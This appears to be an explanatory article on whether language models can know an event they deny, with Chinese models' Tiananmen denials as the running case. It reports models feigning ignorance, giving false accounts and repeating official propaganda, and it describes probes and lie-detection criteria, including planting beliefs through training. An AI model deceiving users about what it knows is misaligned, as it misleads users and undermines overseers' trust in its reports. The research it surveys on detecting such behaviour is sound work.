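# Feigned ignorance in language models: whether a model can know about an event it is trained or told to deny

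## How a model can come to deny an event it has learned about

A language model feigns ignorance when it states or implies that it does not know something it does know. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The best-studied case of feigned ignorance concerns the night of 3 to 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army shot its way into Beijing to end weeks of protest centred on Tiananmen Square, killing several hundred people by the lower estimates. For example, a user asks a model from a Chinese developer what happened in Beijing that day, and the model replies that it has no information about any such event.

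A model that had never encountered the event in training would be right to say it had no information about it. But large models train on much of the web, and several lines of evidence suggest that the models giving this reply did learn about the event. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) described Qwen, the freely available model from the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". That description may be wrong, because a model that has the information but doesn't report it can give the user the same reply as a model that lacks it.

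### How facts get into a model

Developers build a chat model in stages. OpenEuroLLM, a project that trains open models for European languages, lists them in order on its website: data preparation, splitting the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), the long main training run, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. During the main run, called pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are part of post-training, in which the developer trains the model to answer the way they want.

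In pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next would have had a slightly higher probability. Training thus reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the network gave it after reading everything before it. A token adds almost nothing to the sum if the network gave it a probability near 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was.

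A language model learns facts because they help it predict text, not because anyone enters them into a table. For example, the rest of a sentence that begins "The protests in Tiananmen Square ended when" is much easier to predict if you know what happened. A network trained on many accounts of the event therefore predicts better if its parameters encode the gist, which also lets it complete sentences that appear nowhere in its training text. Whether this counts as knowledge is contested, but it is the least that people mean when they say a model has learned about an event.

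What a model learns depends on the text it is trained on. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of censorship have left some subjects, such as collective protest, largely missing from the Chinese-language text that developers use. A model trained only on that text could have a real gap in its knowledge. Chinese state-controlled media also get into training data and can influence how models answer questions about China, according to a study in *Nature* that Osmonbekov (2026) reported on in *Fortune*. The effect extends to American models. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing when the researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English.

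Pretraining alone can therefore bias an answer, but it doesn't explain a flat denial well, because the big Chinese models also learn from text written outside China. In *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*, Warden recalls wondering how the government would keep forbidden information from citizens who could run a model on their own machines, with no internet queries to block. Warden did not foresee that developers would learn to build the censorship into the model itself, even when its training data mention the inconvenient facts many times.

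### Where the answer can stop

Developers build in the denial during post-training. After pretraining alone, a network only continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers first fine-tune it on example conversations, using the same next-token objective as before. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Either step can produce a denial. If the example conversations pair questions about June 1989 with a polite brush-off, or if the scorer marks down any reply that mentions the shooting, the brush-off becomes the most probable reply. Neither step requires the network to lose what it learned earlier. Withheld knowledge is information that a model has and can use but does not state in ordinary use because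 of training or instruction.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) includes a reply of this kind from Qwen3-Next, another Alibaba model. Asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and told to be very specific, the model answered that it would not provide "false or potentially illegal information" and added, "Let's talk about something more positive." The reply opens with "As an AI assistant", which suggests that it came from post-training, since people writing about 1989 do not introduce themselves that way. This evidence is not conclusive, because the web now holds a lot of chatbot output.

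Alibaba lets the public download its models, so anyone can check that the block is in the model itself and not in a service around it. Warden ran Qwen 3 on a laptop with no network calls, asked about Tiananmen Square, and still encountered the censorship.

Further post-training can change the habits that earlier post-training instilled. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a further round of training on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, meant to "reinforce Western values", with 803 test questions to measure the difference. Such habits can also spread from one model to another. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha found the Chinese party line in 17% of the answers of an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. Aleph Alpha attributes this to some 3,500 post-training examples, out of 9.3 million,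 that DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated, but nobody has shown that these examples were the cause. By contrast, Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while a model that other developers had derived from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

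A developer, or a business using the model, can also intervene through the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. The model processes the instructions and the message as one text, and the user normally never sees the instructions. Changing them takes a minute and no training. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and said an employee had added the line without approval. The company removed it.

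An instruction can affect a model's answers on a sensitive topic without mentioning that topic. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) tried a system prompt that said only that the model was working inside a company in a certain country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when that country was mainland China than when it was the United States. Neither the Grok line nor Ozerov's test produced a denial of an event. They are evidence that instructions can change a model's answers, but not that any Chinese developer uses them to suppress discussion of 1989.

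Finally, a company that runs a model as an online service can add a filter, which is separate software that checks the user's question or the model's reply and blocks what it matches. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) records an example. On the night of 17 November 2026, the group asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms such as Weibo take down feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek's interface shows the model's working as it goes. The model found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them, correctly writing that China's internet regulator lists the promotion of "extreme feminism" among the targets of its clean-up campaigns. Then one line replaced all of this text: "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

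A language model adds tokens to the end of its text and cannot erase what it has already sent, so other software must have cleared the screen. The model had just read the material on the web, so the incident is no evidence of what it had learned in training. Pan and Xu found a harsher version on Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu. Users who asked certain questions saw a suggestion to change the topic and start again, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from their history.

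The message DeepSeek's service displayed is almost the same as the one Qwen3-Next's trained network produced, so a user can't tell from the wording which part of the system a message came from. Finding out takes something like Warden's laptop or a lucky screenshot.

Chinese law gives developers a reason to work on several of these parts. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid various kinds of content, including content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening and retraining. Those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration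 of China, before release.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed that registration, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). The regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, says that the developer BaiChuan tightened its rules for collecting web text and that other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content.

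### The kinds of non-answer

Models can fail to answer in ways that leave the user with very different information. Noels, Bied, Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They divided the failures into hard censorship (refusals, error messages, canned denials) and soft censorship, where the model leaves out or plays down something important. That division is too coarse for studying feigned ignorance, because it counts canned replies of "I can't discuss that" and "I have no information on that" as hard censorship, though only the second claims ignorance. This section therefore separates four kinds of failure.

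In an open refusal, the model declines to answer without claiming not to know. Western models do this too. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models that European companies offer. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, refused when asked in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for 4 June 1989, and sometimes cited Chinese law as the reason. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), describes research in which the major American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping and other authoritarian leaders but readily criticised the leaders of democracies. The entry's summary is machine-written, so it deserves some caution. An open refusal is the least deceptive of the four, because the user learns that there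 is something the model will not discuss.

A model can also change the subject by answering a different question. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. DeepSeek did much the same in July 2025, during a scandal over food that had given hundreds of children lead poisoning. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, it replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, and it repeated this reply with slight changes in wording when asked who was responsible.

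The running example here is claimed ignorance, in which the model replies that it does not know. To sort thousands of replies into refusals and real answers, García-Ferrero and colleagues wrote guidelines for a second language model acting as judge. The guidelines define twelve types of refusal. The fifth is "Feigned Ignorance/Amnesia", in which the model "pretends not to know about well-established facts, events, or concepts". The signs are phrases such as "I can't recall" and advice to look up something elementary. In one example, a model asked for the basic principles of evolution replies, "I'm trying to recall what evolution is about, but I'm drawing a blank."

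In their Tiananmen example, the model is asked what happened in the square in 1989. It describes cheerful Chinese New Year celebrations, with 5,000 lanterns, 2,500 performers and 50 types of dumpling, and never mentions the protests. The reply contains no claim of ignorance. It arguably implies ignorance, since a writer who knew about the shooting would be unlikely to respond by describing a festival, but it could equally be classed as a change of subject, or as a false account if the model made up the details.

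A bigger difficulty with the category is that "pretends" is a claim about what the model knows, and the judge sees only the reply. The guidelines allow for genuine gaps, such as when a model admits uncertainty about very specialised or recent matters. In practice, the judge therefore has to infer what the model knows from how well known the topic is. For example, because everyone has heard of evolution, the judge concludes that a model that shows no knowledge of it must be pretending. This is a sensible rule for sorting replies, but it gives only weak evidence about what any particular model knows, and the evidence gets weaker as the event gets more obscure.

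A model can give a false account of a person or event. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned for calling for political reform, it described him as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Mendès France found that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang 69 times out of 70 when asked in Chinese, but never when asked in French or English.

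The two cases may have little in common. Mistral Medium gives the official Chinese position, and only in Chinese. The answer about a Japanese scientist has no propaganda value and seems more like something a model invents when it has little information. Pan and Xu acknowledge that completely inaccurate answers can come from filtering and blocking, or from a model with sparse knowledge making things up. Whether a false account or a claim of ignorance is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true.

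### How often it happens

In the most careful count, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese and five were American, and they dated from 2023 and 2025. The questions came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. With few exceptions, they asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. The results for questions in Chinese were as follows.

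| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

The two groups of models differ clearly in their refusals, but not in their inaccurate answers. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the GPT models, while DeepSeek was noticeably less accurate.

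If the training text explained the refusals, the language of the question should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the Chinese models simply being weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu call this last point only suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low rate equally well, and they stress that an observational study cannot show that the regulations caused the refusals.

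The main limitation for this question is how the researchers detected refusals. They searched short replies for set phrases, including "I cannot" and "sorry" as well as "I do not know" and "I do not have". This method agrees with human readers more than 90% of the time on whether a reply is a non-answer, but it doesn't distinguish open refusals from claims of ignorance. BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate is therefore an upper limit on how often it gave a short claim of ignorance, and the true figure could be far lower.

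Aleph Alpha's benchmark of 28 September 2026 covers newer models and more questions, with 967 hand-picked questions on Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and similar subjects. Jarvis AI reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated the official position, evaded the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and Mistral Small to 92%. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in showing a wide gap between Chinese models and others, but it published its method and sample answers for others to check. Four days after the benchmark, CBS News reported on research showing that Qwen does not acknowledge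 the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Qwen has more than 3 billion downloads, and its users include Airbnb and Uber.

Ozerov put hundreds of sensitive questions to models from several countries and found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. Many endorsed the official position instead, while some criticised the government outright. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and went on to cite the United Nations. So fluent official accounts may be replacing the bare "I have no information", and they are harder for a user to notice.

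The results also depended on how Ozerov asked the questions. Chinese models leaned less towards the official line when they ran inside software for coding agents. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and many more of them then reasoned about which response was expected in the test.

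## What it takes for a language model to know something

Suppose a researcher opens ten new conversations with one model and asks in each what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989. In eight of them the model denies the event, saying either that nothing notable happened or that it has no information. In the other two it correctly describes the protests and the shooting. The network is the same in all ten conversations, but the replies differ because the program running the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the network computes.

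The eight denials are feigned ignorance only if the model knows about the event. Whether it does depends on which philosophical account of knowledge we use, mainly because the accounts differ on what a belief is.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

Most modern discussions of knowledge start from a definition that Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated and argued against. A person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but a justified belief can still be true by luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a man who sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a sheep there, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is justified but true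 only by luck, so most philosophers would deny that he knew.

Fierro and colleagues rewrote five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that a tester could apply them to a language model. They start from a minimal notion of belief, in which a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with a plain statement of each definition. The last two columns of the table show whether agreement or disagreement was more common in each group.

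| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that contradicts p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and a tester can at least partly trace its grounds | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and truthfulness alone causes the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
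| Successful prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant consequences of p | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's store of known statements | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

Only about 38 of the respondents were computer scientists, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points in their results. The questionnaire also left out the requirement about consequences, so philosophers who rejected "true belief" may have been rejecting a weaker definition than the one in the table. When the researchers asked directly whether language models know anything at present, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. More people in both groups said that language models could know something in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer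 scientists).

The true-belief definition is very strict about consequences, since it requires a model to believe everything that follows from what it knows. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Those last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model did not know that they are. Many people would fail in the same way, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The model did meet the prediction definition, which requires only the relevant consequences and allows some errors.

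In the running case, the eight denials count against true belief only if they express confidence in something incompatible with the event. "Nothing notable happened" meets that condition, but "I have no information" doesn't, because it is a statement about the model rather than about Beijing. If all eight denials were like "I have no information", every reply that made a claim about that night would have been correct. A tester would next ask about the event's consequences, such as why European countries stopped selling arms to China in 1989.

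Requiring justification makes the test harder to run. A tester could trace the two correct replies to training text that states the facts, but outsiders cannot do this for Qwen or DeepSeek because the developers don't release that text. The tester could instead ask the model to explain its answer and check each step. The virtue definition appeals to both groups but is the hardest to apply, because nobody has worked out how to show that truthfulness alone caused a network's belief.

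The split between denials and correct descriptions depends on a setting called the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the choice between denial and description comes down to a single token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and the model denies the event in 94% of its replies. At T = 2 the odds become 2 to 1, and it denies the event in 67%. As T approaches 0, the correct description disappears. Changing the temperature does not change what the network has learned, so a 20% share of correct descriptions does not show that the model is 20% confident that the event happened. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the philosophers Keeling and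 Street reject repeated sampling as a measure of a model's confidence for this reason.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

The philosopher Colin Radford told a story in "Knowledge – By Examples" (1966) that challenges every definition of knowledge that starts from belief. In Ambardekar's retelling in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, a French Canadian named Jean sincerely says that he knows no English history, and he needs prompting before he can answer questions about it. He feels that he is only guessing, but he gets many of the dates right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth. Surprised by his answers, Jean concludes that he does know some English history. Radford held that Jean knew the date of the queen's death without believing it.

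If Radford is right, someone can know a thing without being ready to assert it, so the model may know about the shooting despite its eight denials. But Jean is sincerely mistaken about what he knows, and a model in his position would be too. His case could therefore support the claim that the model knows about the shooting, but not that it feigns ignorance.

The usual objection is that Jean is a poor test case. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, quote the philosopher David Armstrong, who thought we should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on firmer evidence, then see what it implies about Jean. Two obvious explanations would avoid the conclusion that Jean knows the date without believing it. He may not know it, because he couldn't have told his right answers from his wrong ones, or he may believe it without having noticed. Radford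 replied to Armstrong that "perhaps it is a clear case", and that philosophers trained on a narrow range of examples had lost the ability to see it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on students at the University of Wisconsin. In their version, Kate has revised the date and recited it to a friend hours earlier, but she panics in the last minute of the exam and writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Of 30 students asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes, but only 37% of another 30 said she believed it. Across five such stories, students said the character had the knowledge in 77% of answers and the belief in 41%.

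But the gap for Kate depends heavily on the word "believe". When students were asked whether she *thought* that the queen died in 1603, 77% said yes. The researchers suspect that some students took "think" to mean "guess". They claim only that Radford's view is not clearly at odds with common sense, and the results support that claim.

One explanation of the pattern borrows Gilbert Ryle's idea that "know" names a capacity to get something right, while "believe" names a tendency to act and speak accordingly. A person can have the capacity without the tendency, just as a juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air and still drop them on most attempts. On this account, the model in the running case knows about the event, because it can describe it, but at best half believes it.

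The capacity has to come from earlier learning and not from luck, and the content of the two correct replies is better evidence of this than their number. If the researcher had asked only a yes-or-no question about whether soldiers fired on protesters, two correct answers in ten would not be evidence of learning. But a model that had learned nothing about the night could hardly produce even one accurate account with dates, places and the sequence of events, unless the question had supplied those details.

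### What would make it a belief

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel treat belief as a matter of dispositions. In the simplest version of this view, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, an agent believes P if it is disposed to behave as if P. The relevant behaviour includes much more than answers to direct questions. A model might deny that a crackdown happened when a user asks about it, but still translate a dissident's memoir correctly or put the crackdown in the right place on a timeline. The more its other behaviour fits the truth, the more the denials look like an exception. If the behaviour is thoroughly mixed, there may be no definite answer to whether the model believes the crackdown happened.

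If a model dodges questions about June 1989 but answers questions about June 1988, it is clearly sensitive to the topic. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because a filter could produce the same pattern using only a list of forbidden dates.

Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain what it does. Beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires, since someone who wants to inform you and someone who wants to stay out of trouble will act differently on the same belief. One explanation of the ten replies is that the model believes the event happened and wants to avoid the subject, but twice failed to. Another is that it has no settled view and its replies vary by chance. The first is worth accepting only if it predicts something the second does not, such as correct answers wherever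 the topic seems harmless.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may guide all the conversations, in which case the shifting answers are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. Which reply is right affects whether the model is feigning ignorance. If each conversation is a separate agent, there may be eight agents with no belief about the event and two that know about it, and none of the ten is pretending. If there is one agent throughout, it has hidden what it knows eight times. The ten replies alone can't show which account is correct, and a further question is whether the believer would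 be the network or the assistant character it presents.

There is some evidence that models act on goals. In a bargaining experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, an early version of ChatGPT offered its partner more after playing the partner's role itself. Coding agents, models that use tools to work through long programming tasks, write plans, follow them and revise them when something fails. But the user sets an agent's goals, and a typical agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. They are much more confident that models have internal states that represent the world.

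The third approach, which has been traced to Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that beliefs are internal states that play the right part in producing behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for finding such states: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Testers need a way to read the internal state, and they usually use a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a network computes while processing a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true.

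Accuracy requires that what the probe reads off is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to be right. But in any list of settled facts, other properties coincide with truth, and a probe can detect one of those instead. One set of probes scored above 80% on simple statements, then fell to between 40% and 60% when the list included sentences with "not". A probe could also detect whether a statement is both true and believed by most Westerners. This matters when testing a Chinese model on Tiananmen Square, because a probe that detects what Western sources report would give a positive reading for the shooting whether or not the model took those sources to be right.

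To be coherent, a model's beliefs must roughly agree with one another, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. A tester can check this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's confidence in the two possibilities adds up to 1. However, an official version of history can also be coherent, even if it is false.

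Uniformity requires that the same method of reading work across different subjects. It matters here because the tester has to develop the probe on undisputed facts, such as the locations of cities, and then trust it on a fact the model is trained or told to deny. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against a single, uniform representation of truth in current models. They call uniformity a pragmatic criterion because a model might track the truth piecemeal, in ways that are hard to read.

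Use requires the model to draw on the state, as a person draws on a belief, when working out what to write. Researchers test this by altering the state and checking whether the answers change. Someone who conceals a fact relies on their belief in it to decide what to leave out, so if a model is feigning ignorance of the shooting, its representation of the shooting should help cause its denials as well as its descriptions. If researchers could erase that representation and the denials continued unchanged, the denials would look more like a reflex triggered by the wording of the question.

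### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a less demanding standard that requires only a certain causal structure, not belief. It comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described tacit knowledge as something between storing a rule explicitly, as a database does, and merely behaving in line with it. Davies set three conditions, which Budding applies to facts. The system's inputs and outputs must be about something (semantic description). A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that concern the same fact (causal systematicity). Those inputs must also share an internal property that activates the mechanism (syntactic structure).

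Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition, because a word such as "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding answers that similar inputs to a language model produce patterns that lie close together, and that this closeness serves the same purpose as an identical shared property.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited single facts inside a model called GPT-J. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to another city, the model gave the new location even when questions were worded differently, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. When they placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned the Brandenburg Gate as a sight on the walk there. A model that had memorised each question with its answer would have changed only one reply. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits don't carry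 over to other questions, and some disturb other facts. A later study also found that edits elsewhere in the network work about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact.

If editing a single mechanism changed both of the correct replies about 1989, along with the answers to reworded and indirect questions, the model would have tacit knowledge of the event, no matter how often it denied it. Philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. A speaker can tacitly follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, and can use the rule only for speaking, whereas a person can use a belief for many purposes. Budding sets that dispute aside. It is less pressing in the running example than in the case of grammar, because the model sometimes states the fact in plain words.

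### The case that models know nothing

Sceptics can explain the ten replies without mentioning beliefs. Training set the probabilities that the model would describe the event or deny it, and the ten replies were sampled from those probabilities. On this view, once the probabilities have been described, "what the model really takes to be true" explains nothing more. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, has argued that a model on its own knows nothing, because basically all it does is predict sequences.

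In an argument about meaning, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing the islands. When one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other, the octopus has no idea what the message is about. A model that has processed only text is in the same position when it writes about Beijing. If it cannot connect its words to the world, neither its denials nor its descriptions express a belief.

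The standard reply to the point about prediction is that it confuses the goal of training with how a network reaches it. Millière and Buckner call this confusion the redescription fallacy and add that post-training optimises models for things besides prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but still produced creatures that track the truth in some domains. Keeping track of the world may similarly help a model predict text about it.

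Learning to predict can be enough to give a network an internal state that represents something and that the network uses. In an experiment with the board game Othello, researchers trained a small network to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without describing the board or the rules. Probes could then read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the internal record of a square, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. But Othello is a small, closed world, and later work suggests that even there the network relies on a large collection of local rules rather than one consistent picture of the board. It is an open question whether a chat model represents the events of 1989 in a comparable way.

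Many philosophers reply to the argument about meaning that people can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone born in 2005 who has never left Norway can talk about the Tiananmen protests, because a chain of other speakers connects their words to people who were there. A model that learns from those speakers' writing may inherit the connection, according to theories based on Saul Kripke's. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, a requirement some philosophers would drop. It is unclear whether a model intends anything. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many models now process images as well as text, so an argument about text alone would no longer apply to those models.

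None of these replies addresses the instability of the model's answers, which is the stronger part of the sceptical case. They support the claim that a model *could* have beliefs, but not that this model, which gave eight denials and two descriptions, has one about June 1989.

Some writers think the debate sets too high a standard. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the fact that people routinely say, and mean literally, that a chatbot answered their question. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so a good reason to accept that a chatbot answers is also a good reason to accept that it has beliefs. The argument is of limited help in the running case, where the model answered ten times, because it seems to support ascribing ignorance to the model eight times and knowledge twice.

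Many engineers use an even less demanding test. Fierro and colleagues describe a common practice since 2019 of crediting a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Two accurate descriptions are more than enough to pass that test.

Sceptics who doubt that language models know anything can still agree that a model has information it doesn't give out. Some philosophers compare language models to libraries, whose books have meaning because people wrote them. A library has no beliefs, but one that owns a book and leaves it out of the catalogue differs from one that never bought it. Sceptics will still object to the word "feigned", and may doubt that a model asserts anything at all.

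### Three working criteria

People who build lie detectors for models need a usable rule for what a model believes, even while philosophers disagree. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set out to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if it meets any one of three criteria: evidence in the context, neutral elicitation, or belief instilled by training. Because these are criteria for belief, not knowledge, a model with a mistaken belief could utter a "knowing falsehood" that is in fact true.

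A model meets the criterion of contextual evidence if the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result that states it. If a user pasted in a newspaper report of the shooting and the model still denied that anyone had been shot, a reader could label the denial from the transcript alone. But the model might not have registered the report, or might not have considered the newspaper reliable. The criterion also doesn't cover what a model learned in training, so it doesn't help with cases like DeepSeek's interrupted answer about feminist posts.

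Neutral elicitation compares two contexts. The original context contains a pressure or incentive that, given how the developer trained the model, should push it towards denying the statement. The tester removes that pressure with the smallest possible change, and the model must then make the statement with high probability. The altered context must not contain a competing incentive. The two correct replies in the running case don't meet this criterion, because the researcher removed no pressure and two in ten is not a high probability. The case would probably meet it if the model had started with a system prompt telling it to avoid sensitive topics, and described the shooting nine times out of ten once the researcher removed that prompt.

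The tester has to judge how high the probability must be and which change counts as the smallest. A harder problem is that post-training may have taught the model to deny the event whenever a question brings it up, in which case no rewording can remove the pressure and still ask about the event. Rewording can also add pressure. For example, an instruction to speak frankly about China's crimes may lead an agreeable model to confirm any crime the user suggests. If the model still denies the event in the altered context, some pressure may remain, or the model may never have learned about the event.

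Under the criterion of belief instilled by training, a model counts as believing a statement if it predicts a body of training text well and could not have done so without internalising the statement. The training can be the developer's own or a later round by researchers who want to plant a belief. The criterion works best when researchers plant the belief, because they know exactly what the text contained. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider it safe to assume that any competent model believes well-known facts. That assumption is least safe for facts that a developer has a reason to suppress.

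Texts about June 1989 also contradict each other. A network could learn to predict both a Hong Kong newspaper and the *People's Daily* by learning what each prints, without taking either to be right. If a developer then trains the model on a false account until the model has internalised it, pretraining is a reason to think the model believes that soldiers fired on the crowd, and the later training is a reason to think it believes they did not. The criteria provide no way to decide which belief the model still holds when it denies the event.

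## Four reasons a model may say it does not know

A model may tell a user "I have no record of soldiers shooting protesters in Beijing in June 1989" for any of four reasons. The shooting may be withheld knowledge, which the model learned but post-training or a system prompt keeps out of its ordinary answers. It may be removed knowledge, which the model once had but further training made unavailable to it. The model may have an overwritten belief, because its developer trained it on a false account of what happened until it treated the account as true and did not merely repeat it. Or the shooting may be absent knowledge, which the model never learned, perhaps because its training text didn't mention it.

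Only the model that withholds knowledge feigns ignorance. The other three answers are sincere, if a model can be sincere, although the model with the overwritten belief is wrong about Beijing. One model can be in several of these states at once. It might withhold the fact that soldiers fired, hold a false belief about why they fired, and never have learned the names of most of the dead.

### Masks and finks

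Withheld knowledge is a puzzle for any account that ties knowledge or belief to behaviour. If a model never describes the shooting when users ask about it, in what sense is it still disposed to do so? Philosophers have studied the same puzzle with simpler objects, such as drinking glasses.

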